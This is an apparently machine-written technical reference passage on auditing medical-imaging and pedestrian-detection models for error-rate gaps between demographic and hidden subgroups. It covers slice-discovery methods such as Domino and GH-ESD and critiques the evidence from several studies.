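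The largest age gap was 100 points, for breathing tubes inserted through the neck, which means the model found the tube in every patient in one age group and none in the other. Only 163 images showed such a tube, and patients aged 18 to 40 supplied about 9% of the whole collection, so only around 14 of those images may have come from the younger group. The comparison with radiologists and the results from the much larger MIMIC-CXR collection are better evidence of bias than the gaps for rare findings.

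Improving a model's overall accuracy doesn't reliably narrow the gaps between groups. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained three add-ons for the foundation model Rad-DINO to recognise eight findings, without changing the model itself. They resampled the test images so that demographic groups were the same size and had the same disease prevalence. The most complex add-on had the highest overall AUROC for every finding, including 0.86 for pneumonia, compared with 0.79 for the simplest. Yet it narrowed the gaps between racial groups for lung lesions and widened them for pneumonia. Only the gaps between frontal and side views shrank fairly consistently.

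Gupta and colleagues measured only AUROC, so their results can't show whether a shared threshold would produce different miss rates. A hospital would have to test that at the threshold it intends to use.

### Testing the audit itself

An audit can find no significant gap between groups either because the model has none or because the audit failed to detect one. Real patient data rarely show which is true, so *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested an audit on artificial records with built-in gaps. The records covered 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and included 15 traits, such as race, sex, income and insurance. The models received clinical data that correlated with these traits, but not the traits themselves.

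KAISEN has five phases:

1. Split the patients by each trait and flag groups that are too small to test.
2. Measure the gaps, using permutation tests and the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.
3. Look for the cause of each gap.
4. Adjust the model's scores or thresholds to reduce it.
5. Monitor the gap over time.

For each trait, Roy and colleagues recorded the largest difference between any two groups in either sensitivity or false-alarm rate. In one diabetes model, this difference was 55 points for insurance, while the largest difference in AUROC was only 0.10. As in the example of groups A and B, AUROC reflected little of the gap in the errors that patients would experience.

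They also estimated the smallest gap that each comparison could reliably detect:

Minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[ 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n ]

Here n is the number of ill patients in the smallest group and 0.3 is an assumed rate. The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. These are the results for four traits, averaged over the 16 diseases:

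| Trait | Gap found | Ill patients in smallest group | Minimum detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker because one racial group contained only about nine ill patients. The age gap was not significant for any disease, but even a gap three times as large would have been hard to detect. Reporting only "no significant difference by age" would therefore be misleading. The formula is only a rough guide, since the race gaps were well below its minimum and still significant for 11 diseases.

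Combining traits makes the groups smaller still. The average gap across combinations of race and insurance was 70 points, but the smallest group had only about three ill patients. Roy and colleagues had not planned to test these combinations for significance and did not treat the gaps as findings. This is a problem for any audit, because the largest gaps may be in groups too small to test.

Roy and colleagues also ask auditors to choose a measure that fits the decision. For sepsis alerts, they recommend comparing miss rates at a fixed alarm rate, because delayed treatment can be fatal. For predictions of death in intensive care, they recommend checking calibration, for example whether about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% die. Doctors and families may use the predicted risk to decide how far to continue treatment, so a poorly calibrated prediction can mislead them even if the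 model ranks patients correctly.

Setting a separate threshold for each insurance group reduced the error-rate gap in all 48 test runs, by an average of 29 points. Recalibrating the scores for each group reduced it in only 19. But Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn against treating separate thresholds as an easy solution. A small group may not have enough patients to set its threshold accurately, and combining traits quickly increases the number of thresholds needed. Race also has unclear boundaries, and people may describe their own race differently at different times. Sometimes the only way to equalise both error rates is to make the model worse for one group, which is hard to defend in medicine.

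### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

The same audit works for road scenes if people label the pedestrians. In *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images. Two people independently labelled the apparent age group and sex of each pedestrian who was at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. The researchers matched detections to pedestrians using the usual overlap threshold of 0.5.

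On average, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, a gap of 20.1 points. All eight missed a significantly larger share of children than of adults. The same was true for 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set, far more than chance would produce. The images included only 591 children and 19,524 adults, but that is enough to establish a gap this large. For Cascade R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors, the gap was 21 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 18 to 25, assuming each pedestrian is an independent case.

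Greater accuracy did not remove the age gap. Cascade R-CNN missed 5% of adults but 27% of children. CSP had the smallest gap but missed more of both groups (38% of adults and 50% of children), so a developer who tried only to minimise the gap would choose a worse detector.

The average miss rates were much higher at night:

| Pedestrians | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
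| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Light-skinned | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Dark-skinned | 27.2% | 44.0% |

By day, the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate. At night, all eight missed more women than men, and the difference was significant for six of them. In the overall figures, the gap was only 1.2 points and not significant.

The detectors missed children much more often than adults both by day and at night, and nearly two in three children went undetected at night. Li and colleagues conclude that darkness increases the bias against children, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gap grew from 22.5 percentage points by day to 25.5 at night, but only about 70 children appeared in the night images, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The ratio fell, with the detectors missing children 2.2 times as often as adults by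 day and 1.7 times as often at night.

### How a skin-tone gap disappeared

In the first version of the study, the detectors missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often than light-skinned ones, by an average of 7.52 points. In a later version, the gap was 0.44 points in the other direction. Almost all of the change came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. These are their miss rates in images without rain:

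| | First version: light-skinned | First version: dark-skinned | Later version: light-skinned | Later version: dark-skinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |

The average gap hardly changed for the other six detectors, which missed dark-skinned pedestrians more often by 1.2 percentage points in the first version and 1.1 in the later one.

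Li and colleagues probably used more capable versions of YOLOX and RetinaNet the second time, since both also missed far fewer men, women and adults. But greater capability doesn't easily explain why the miss rate fell by about 30 points in one group and only two in the other. A mistake in the first measurement is also possible. Either way, the original figure is not good evidence that pedestrian detectors in general are worse at recognising people with dark skin. The later average doesn't show that every detector is equally accurate for both groups, because opposite gaps can cancel out. RetinaNet missed light-skinned pedestrians 3.9 points more often overall, while CSP missed dark-skinned pedestrians 3.4 points more often.

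### Pose and partly hidden bodies

A recorded group can be based on pose rather than demographics. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The images already had each person's joint positions marked, so a program could work out whether their legs were together, whether an elbow was bent and which way they were facing.

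At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors' average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people whose legs were straight and close together than for people with bent or separated legs. It was 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than for people facing the car, and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so these gaps matter more than their size suggests. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle had a larger effect, raising the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for a joint in the arm or shoulder and 4.7 for part of the head. A person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car is therefore especially easy to miss, even if their face is clearly visible.

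With this many pedestrians, a difference of half a percentage point can be statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also reported Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference that doesn't depend on the number of cases:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Miss rates of 20% and 10% give an h of 0.28. The average h was 0.16 for leg position and 0.55 for a hidden ankle or knee. Pose gaps of 0.2 or more were classed as medium to high, so the average gap for leg position is real but fairly small by this standard.

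The gaps also depended on the confidence threshold. For a detector called F2DNet, the leg-position gap grew from 0.9 points with no threshold to 10.8 points at a threshold of 0.75, and the overall miss rate rose from 4% to 40%. An audit at one threshold is weak evidence about a car that uses another, so developers who raise the threshold to prevent needless braking should repeat the comparison.

### Do camera tests apply to cars with lidar and radar?

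Both pedestrian studies used single camera images. Many automated vehicles also have lidar and radar, and their sensors capture the same person in many successive frames. A developer could reasonably object that a research detector's miss rate is weak evidence of how often such a vehicle would fail to detect a child.

The objection is right about the numbers, which do not show that a robotaxi overlooks 44% of children. Lidar also supplies its own light, so there is little reason to expect the night-time gap between men and women to be the same in vehicles that use it. The Uber vehicle in Tempe, for example, detected the woman in the dark well before it hit her.

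It is a weaker reason to expect no gap at all. A child is a smaller target than an adult for a laser as well as a camera, so fewer measurements will fall on the child at the same distance. Extra frames help only if the errors differ between them. If each frame had a 44% chance of a miss, independent of the other frames, a detector would miss a child in ten successive frames only about three times in 10,000. But the child will still be small and the street still dark in the next frame, so the misses will tend to repeat.

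Real crash records can't yet answer the question, because Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes are too few to compare children with adults. Developers could answer it by running the same audit on the combined output of all their sensors and measuring how far away the system first detects each person. The published gaps are already a more direct warning for cars that rely on cameras alone.

### Biased labels and harder cases

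Another objection is that a measured gap may come from errors in the labels rather than from the model. Programs extracted many of the chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports, and either the program or the radiologist may be less accurate for some groups. Suppose 20 of 100 women labelled as ill are healthy. A model that classifies all 100 correctly will appear to miss 20% of ill women.

Biased labels can also hide a gap. If radiologists recognise disease in 95 of 100 ill men but only 80 of 100 ill women, a model that copies their labels exactly has a measured miss rate of zero for both sexes, but actually misses 5% of ill men and 20% of ill women. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that their labels may already contain such errors, because doctors are known to underdiagnose some of the same groups. Doubts about labels therefore don't justify assuming that the true gap is smaller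 than the measured one.

Statistical tools can't reliably identify the cause of a gap in error rates without outside knowledge. KAISEN's third phase is meant to distinguish gaps caused by misleading inputs from gaps caused by bad labels. It replaces the suspected inputs with values typical of another group and checks how much the predictions change. The method was right in all 144 test cases when Roy and colleagues gave it the correct list of suspect inputs. When they gave it the wrong list, it missed all 48 cases with misleading inputs, and its output didn't show the failure. The better check is to have several specialists relabel a sample from each group, or to compare the labels with the results of a more reliable test.

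Cases may also be harder in one group than another. Lung lesions were more common among the patients whose disease the chest X-ray classifiers missed than among ill patients generally, and fluid around the lungs was less common. A group with a larger share of lesions will have a higher miss rate even if the model misses each disease equally often in every group. If a model misses 40% of lesions and 10% of fluid cases, it will miss 16% of cases in a group with 20 lesions and 80 fluid cases, and 28% in a group with 60 lesions and 40 fluid cases. Comparing the groups separately for each disease would remove this 12-point gap.

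Khoshkdahan and colleagues similarly checked for size by repeating their analysis on pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. Every pose gap kept its direction and most changed little, so the small size of distant pedestrians does not explain these gaps. Size is a more likely explanation for the age gap. Li and colleagues found that children had smaller boxes than adults and that undetected pedestrians had smaller boxes than detected ones, but they did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image, which would show how much of the gap remains.

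In medicine, the difficulty of the cases does not fully explain the gaps in error rates between groups. Yang and colleagues tested radiologists on the same images as CheXzero and found smaller gaps between groups, so at least some of the model's extra misses were avoidable. Even when a group's cases really are harder, its members still face the higher miss rate. The remedy depends on the cause. If a detector misses children because they look small, more photographs of children may not be enough, and the car may need sharper cameras or a lower speed near schools.

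## Finding groups that nobody recorded

Auditors can compare error rates between groups only if somebody recorded which cases belong to each group. Hospital files usually give a patient's age and sex, but they rarely note that a tube crosses the X-ray, and few road images come with a note that a cyclist is half hidden behind a van. A hidden subgroup is one that the records don't identify, even though the model's error rate is different for it. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, called this problem hidden stratification and pointed out that a single label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in density and position.

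### Collapsed lungs without a chest drain

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared how well a model detected collapsed lungs in patients with and without a chest drain, the usual treatment. Its training data came from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, in which many of the patients with collapsed lungs already had a drain. The model's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Its positive results were correct 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without.

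The difference did not show in the overall score because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain. The share may be different in the whole collection. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used drain labels for 3,543 collapsed lungs from the same source and found drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women. Some of those labels came from people without medical training, which may explain part of the difference.

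Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding hidden subgroups, and reported differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important ones.

In **fuller labelling**, specialists list the subgroups that might matter and label the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the thigh bone. This method directly measures performance on every subgroup on the list, but labelling every possible subgroup would take too long.

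In an **error review**, as in the medical algorithmic audit, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist found the drain problem this way, after noticing that many of the collapsed lungs the model missed had no drain, and then labelled the drains in the test images to measure the effect. Reviewers can miss a dangerous subgroup if it is so rare that it accounts for only one or two of the errors.

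**Clustering.** A program sorts similar images into clusters and compares the model's error rate in each. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied a simple version to X-rays of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. The program had nearly separated treated from untreated patients without any drain labels. Clustering helped little on X-rays of bones and joints. Metal implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, even though the model was much better at recognising implants (AUROC 0.98) than degenerative joint disease (0.76).

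### The steps of slice discovery

Slice discovery develops the clustering approach. Programs differ in the details, but a full audit has five steps:

1. Represent each case as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar images have similar lists.
2. Cluster the cases, usually taking account of their labels and the model's answers as well as their vectors.
3. Rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them.
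4. Describe what the cases in the worst clusters have in common.
5. Check on fresh data that the model really does badly on such cases.

The vectors can come from the model under test or from another model. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, for ordinary photographs, and trained similar models on X-rays and their reports. CLIP's vectors recovered planted subgroups in photographs much more accurately than vectors from the classifier under test. A classifier that ignores the difference between two kinds of image may give them nearly identical vectors, which clustering can't separate. CLIP's advantage was smaller when the classifier had learned to rely on a misleading cue, probably because a classifier has to represent a cue to use it.

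### Domino's mixture model

For the second step, Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that the data are a mixture of clusters, each with its own typical images, labels and model answers. Their program, Domino, looks for the clusters that make the following total as large as possible:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ [ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ ]

The inner sum runs over the clusters j and the outer sum over the cases i. The factors are:

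- P(Sⱼ), the share of all cases that belong to cluster j.
- P(zᵢ | Sⱼ), how typical the case's vector z is of the cluster. Domino calculates it from a bell-shaped distribution around the cluster's centre.
- P(yᵢ | Sⱼ), the share of the cluster's cases that have the same label y as this one.
- P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ), the share of the cluster's cases for which the model gave the same answer ŷ.
- γ (gamma), an exponent that sets how much labels and answers count compared with the images. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10.

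The formula multiplies the factors on the assumption that vectors, labels and answers are independent within each cluster. Domino starts with rough clusters that each hold mostly one kind of result, such as misses or false alarms. It then alternates between estimating how likely each case is to belong to each cluster and updating the clusters with those estimates.

In this invented example, most images in cluster A show a chest drain and most in cluster B do not, although Domino has no record of drains. One X-ray lies exactly halfway between the two cluster centres. Its label is "collapsed", but the model predicted "normal".

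| Factor | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| How typical the vector is | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Share labelled "collapsed" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share answered "normal" | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product with γ = 0 | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| Product with γ = 1 | 0.017 | 0.035 |

When γ is 0, the labels and answers have no effect, and the X-ray has an 80% chance of belonging to A because A is larger. When γ is 1, it has a 67% chance of belonging to B, where misses are common. When γ is 10, the odds in favour of B are more than 250 million to one.

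The effect is less extreme with real images, because a vector has many numbers and each contributes to how typical the vector is. Domino shortens long vectors to 128 numbers. If the X-ray fitted A better than B by a factor of only 1.18 on each of the 128, that would cancel the effect of the model's answer even with γ at 10. A low γ therefore tends to produce clusters of similar images on which the model may do well, while a high γ produces clusters full of errors that may have little else in common.

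Domino ranks clusters by the gap between the share of cases labelled "collapsed" and the share for which the model gave that answer. In cluster B, these shares are 90% and 20%, so B ranks high. In A, both are 90%, so A ranks low. A cluster with equal numbers of misses and false alarms would also rank low despite its errors, so it helps that Domino starts by putting different kinds of error in separate clusters.

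Domino can also suggest a description for a cluster, because CLIP and similar models give text and images comparable vectors. It subtracts the average vector of the cluster's most common class from the cluster's own average vector, then picks the phrase whose vector best matches the difference. For chest X-rays, the phrases came from radiologists' reports.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of dataset and model, each with a known weak subgroup. They had made each subgroup rare, mislabelled it or linked it to a misleading cue. Domino identified 36% of these subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It did worst on rare ones. For misleading cues in photographs, sorting cases by their label and the model's answer worked better than the mixture model. In some of the apparent failures, Domino may have found other real weaknesses that nobody had labelled.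 Even so, finding nothing with Domino is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden weak subgroups, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can create a false sense of security.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues applied a simplified version of Domino to their enlarged-heart classifier, which detected 47% of enlarged hearts overall. Their 223,228 chest X-rays came with unusually detailed records, so they could compare the groups the method found with recorded ones. They left the labels out of the formula so that a hospital could also use the method on patients without a confirmed diagnosis. They fitted the clusters on 22,263 images and measured the classifier's performance on 22,281 others.

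Across 17 recorded groups, including men, women, Black patients and patients over 60, sensitivity ranged from 0.39 to 0.60. Across the 15 discovered groups, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. Bissoto and colleagues then looked for recorded traits that were unusually common in each discovered group. These are five of the groups:

| Group | What its images had in common | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
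| A5 | the classifier's answer was "enlarged" | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| A10 | answer "enlarged", pacemakers, X-rays taken from behind | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| A0 | men with a high body mass index | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| A14 | support devices, otherwise unknown | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| A6 | unknown | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The groups were most strongly linked to how staff had taken the image, such as from the front or the side, and to objects such as tubes. Most groups were only weakly linked to race and sex. This is a good reason to look beyond demographic records, but the range of sensitivities is much weaker evidence than it seems.

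### Gaps that the method can create

Suppose someone splits patients into two groups by whether the model classifies them as ill or healthy. In the first group, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is zero, because every patient there received a positive prediction. In the second, the figures are reversed. These gaps are the largest possible, but they don't show which kinds of patient the model misclassifies.

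Bissoto and colleagues' program used the classifier's answers to form its groups, and A5 looks very much like a collection of positive answers. Based on the classifier's overall results, about 58% of its positive answers should be right. Accuracy in A5 was 61%, which is close to what a random collection of positive answers would give.

Because many of the positive answers fall in A5, fewer remain for the other groups, which lowers their sensitivity. Sensitivity was below the overall 0.47 in 11 of the other 14 groups. The low end of the range may therefore also be partly a product of the method.

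AUROC is also affected, even though it does not depend on a threshold. It was 0.67 in A5 and 0.86 overall. Selecting only high scores lowers AUROC because it removes many of the easy comparisons between clearly ill and clearly healthy patients. The ten invented X-rays in the first table of this reference have an AUROC of 0.875. Among the four that score above 0.5, the one true case scores higher than only two of the other three, so the AUROC falls to 0.67 with the same model.

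Fresh test images don't solve this either. The program uses the classifier's answer to group those images too, so the same gaps reappear.

Comparison with the recorded groups is a better check. A0 consisted largely of men with a high body mass index, and the classifier's sensitivity to enlarged hearts in this group was only 0.10. But its sensitivity was 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for all patients with an index above 40. When Bissoto and colleagues repeated the search with vectors from a medical image model, they found a group of older patients with a sensitivity of 0.17, compared with 0.45 for all patients over 60. They suggest sending patients with such traits for manual assessment, but given these figures, a hospital that did so would probably be selecting patients by the wrong trait.

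*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, varied γ. As γ rose, the gaps between groups grew, and eventually the images in each group had less in common. For skin lesions, the team chose a γ of 50 and found a group of 738 images in which accuracy was only 5%. Just 17 of the lesions were malignant, so the model must have labelled at least 684 of the 721 harmless ones malignant. The group could be a real kind of lesion that the model misclassifies, but collecting the images that a model labels positive for a rare cancer would give roughly the same result.

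An auditor can tell the two explanations apart by clustering with only the images, not the model's answers. Alternatively, the auditor can describe the group in words, find every image that fits the description, whatever the model's answer, and measure the error rate on all of them.

A test with planted marks showed that the method can find real groups. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or both to X-rays, more often when the heart was enlarged, and trained a classifier on the images. The method was given no record of the marks but separated all four combinations, and its groups reflected the true differences in accuracy. An audit using records of only one mark missed the much larger accuracy gap caused by the other. But both marks were easy to see, so the test doesn't show how well the method would find a subtle difference between patients.

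### Reports, records and outlines

Hospitals have radiologists' reports and technical records as well as images. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, added the reports and records to the vectors and tested whether this helped to find their three planted failures. The scores below are precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten most strongly assigned images that belong to the planted group. The last row shows the share of all misclassified images that had the planted trait.

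| Information used | Support devices as a shortcut | Rare side views | Wrong labels on frontal views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and records | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and records | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Records only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The most impressive score, 0.91, was for side views, but the technical records state the view, so an ordinary comparison of recorded groups would have found this subgroup. The more useful result is that adding records to the image improved all three scores. For wrong labels, the improvement was slight, and clustering images alone did no better than looking at all the errors together.

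The scores also somewhat overstate how well the program would work in practice. In each run, it returned up to five groups, and Liu, Bhatia and Fetit reported the one that best matched the planted failure. A real auditor wouldn't know which group to choose.

Reports did help to explain the groups. The program looked for words that were more common in the reports and records of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. It found words such as "tube" and "line" for the shortcut, "lateral" for the side views, and "portable" for the wrong labels. "Portable" makes sense because staff take portable X-rays from the front, but someone who didn't know this could easily have blamed the portable machines.

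Slice discovery is harder for segmentation models, which give each pixel a class to outline a tumour or a pedestrian. An image may have no single answer to mark right or wrong, and per-pixel accuracy can hide a serious miss. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills less than half a percent of a 1,280 × 720 image, so a model could miss the person completely and still label over 99% of the pixels correctly.

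*SEG4SEG* (Weng, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) adapted slice discovery to medical segmentation and tested it on four kinds of artificial failure and two real ones. It found that the adapted methods can identify systematic errors without subgroup labels. *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2024) looked for repeated confusions between classes in road scenes, such as a model often labelling pedestrians as parking meters. It found coherent errors of this general kind in two modern models trained on Berkeley Deep Drive, a large set of driving images.

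### Testing guesses about road scenes

Object detectors pose another problem because they can succeed and fail within the same image. A detector may find nine of the ten cars in a street image and miss one because a tree hides it. If a program clusters whole images, the nine successes can obscure the miss, and the program may group images by the type of street rather than by the presence of a tree. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with guesses about individual objects and tests each guess.

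The guesses come from two sources. A language model lists reasons a detector might fail at a task, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. A second model, which handles both images and text, describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring traits into further guesses. The image-and-text model then answers yes or no to whether each object fits a guess. The program calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the strength of the two possible answers.

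If the guess is right, errors should become more common as the score rises. Suppose the guess is "bicycle partly hidden by a person", and the detector misses 20% of bicycles that score about 0.5, 35% of those at 0.7 and 50% of those at 0.9. The miss rate rises by 0.3 while the score rises by 0.4, so the slope is 0.75. GH-ESD keeps guesses with a slope above 0.2. It rejected "very distant cars" because errors did not rise consistently with the score.

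The program looks for the steepest slope in any part of the range, even one with as few as five objects, so a single miss in the wrong place could make a bad guess look right. To check this, Zhang and colleagues also tried a test that requires a strong and statistically significant trend, and it worked about equally well.

They built a benchmark of more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the KITTI driving dataset. Three researchers looked through detectors' errors and defined 21 weak subgroups, and annotators spent 1,500 hours finding the objects that belonged to each. GH-ESD's average precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method, which searches combinations of simple tags. These are some of the results for objects found on or near roads:

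| Weak subgroup | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|
| Red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs | 1.0 |
| Dumpsters mistaken for trucks | 1.0 |
| People inside cars missed | 0.9 |
| Partly hidden cars missed | 0.8 |
| Bicycles missed when seen from the front or back with a person riding or pushing them | 0.8 |
| Cars with open doors mistaken for trucks | 0.4 |
| Pushchairs mistaken for bicycles | 0.2 |

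Several of these matter for safety. A car that detects a stop sign where there is none may brake in moving traffic, and a car that predicts movement from an object's class may predict that a dumpster will drive away. Engineers could not tell from tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden" that the rider hides the bicycle, but they can work out from a full description which images to collect.

GH-ESD also produced few enough descriptions that an engineer could read them all in an afternoon. Of its 102 descriptions, 74% matched a defined subgroup, and together they covered 90% of the subgroups. The tag-based method produced 3,666 combinations, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the subgroups.

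The benchmark is easier than real use because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's answers with correct ones for every object outside the defined subgroups, so the program never had to distinguish a systematic error from scattered ones. The benchmark also used subgroups that people had already noticed. In real use, the program can test a guess only if the dataset contains enough matching images.

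GH-ESD scored even better on segmentation, with an average precision at 10 of 0.81 over 21 weak subgroups. But most of these subgroups involved objects such as sliced fruit, beds and books, so the result is weak evidence about how well it would work on segmented road scenes.

Finding a weak subgroup can help developers fix it. Zhang and colleagues used their scores for bicycles partly hidden by a person to give failure-prone cases extra weight when retraining a detector. The detector's score for bicycles, on a standard scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images raised it to 28.6. Some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was one fifth as high in the ordinary retraining and so changed the model in smaller steps.

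### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Most slice discovery tools leave the last steps to a person, who looks at a group of images, decides what they have in common and chooses what to fix. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people get this right. The researchers showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where they thought an object detector was failing. Some groups came from Domino, some came from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were errors picked at random. The researchers then collected new photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that kind of object.

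They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Domino did significantly better than random errors, while PlaneSpot's advantage could have been due to chance. Even with Domino, about one in four descriptions would have led developers to investigate a problem that was absent or smaller than 20 points.

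Descriptions of coherent groups were no more reliable than descriptions of messy ones. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. This is because these tools look for errors. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in all weathers, and a dataset includes 200 pedestrians in snow. A tool may group the 20 that the detector missed, and anyone who looks at them will blame the snow, because the group leaves out the 180 that the detector found. Bissoto and colleagues may have been misled in the same way by the heavy men in group A0.

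People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, each student gave a different description. Radiologists looking at X-rays or engineers looking at street scenes might do better because they know the subject, but they would often have to spot much subtler differences.

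### When is a discovered group real?

Coherence is still useful, because developers can't collect more examples of a group that nobody can describe. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) similarly warns that the groups found by slice discovery may have no clear clinical meaning, and proposes tying them to traits that people can interpret. Bissoto and colleagues reply that a hospital can still send patients in an unexplained group to a specialist. That is reasonable if the group's high error rate isn't just a result of how the patients were sorted, but the hospital can't easily check this without knowing what the patients have in common.

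Replication on new cases is stronger evidence, because the worst of 15 groups may look bad partly by chance. The evidence is stronger still if a different method finds the same group. The pacemaker group appeared with both sets of vectors, with sensitivities of 0.77 and 0.78, but this is only modest support because both searches used the same images and the same classifier's answers.

Bissoto and colleagues also retrained the classifier to do better on this group. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images that other researchers had checked for pacemakers. The test set had only 200 of those images, so the improvement could be due to chance.

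The most convincing evidence identifies a cause that predicts what will happen when someone changes the data. A description from an outside program such as CLIP may not identify that cause. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that CLIP can describe what a group of images looks like without any connection to how the failing model reached its answers. The paper uses models that first predict named concepts, such as an asymmetrical skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those concepts. Changing one concept shows how much it affects the diagnosis, so researchers can trace an error to the concept behind it. This explanation is more direct, but the method works only for models built in this way, and most medical and driving models are not.

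Olesen and colleagues found groups on which an ordinary classifier performed differently, then tested a possible cause. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of each, and some researchers suspected differences in anatomy. Olesen and colleagues separated images of patients with a collapsed lung from those without, clustered each set, and found that the best and worst clusters had different proportions of images showing chest drains. The classifier also gave higher scores to images with drains in both sexes, whether or not the lung was collapsed.

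Drains may explain the gap between the sexes. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one of the two datasets, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain, so a classifier that relied on drains would have different error rates for each sex. When men and women were given equal shares of drains in the test images, the gap shrank, and the difference in AUROC went from highly significant to not significant. A small gap may remain, but anatomy is now a less likely explanation for most of the original gap. A hospital that compared only men and women would have found the gap but not the role of drains.

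The same method revealed a cue that nobody had reported before. For atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses air, the clusters differed in how many images showed heart monitor cables. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared in 95% of the images checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with it, cables appeared in 50% of those from the worst cluster and 99% of those from the best. The classifier apparently treated cables as a sign of disease. Olesen and colleagues found this by labelling only 100 images from each cluster instead of the whole dataset. They did not repeat the balancing test with cables, so it is unclear whether cables also explain the gap between men and women for this condition.

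## Testing whether a model relies on misleading cues

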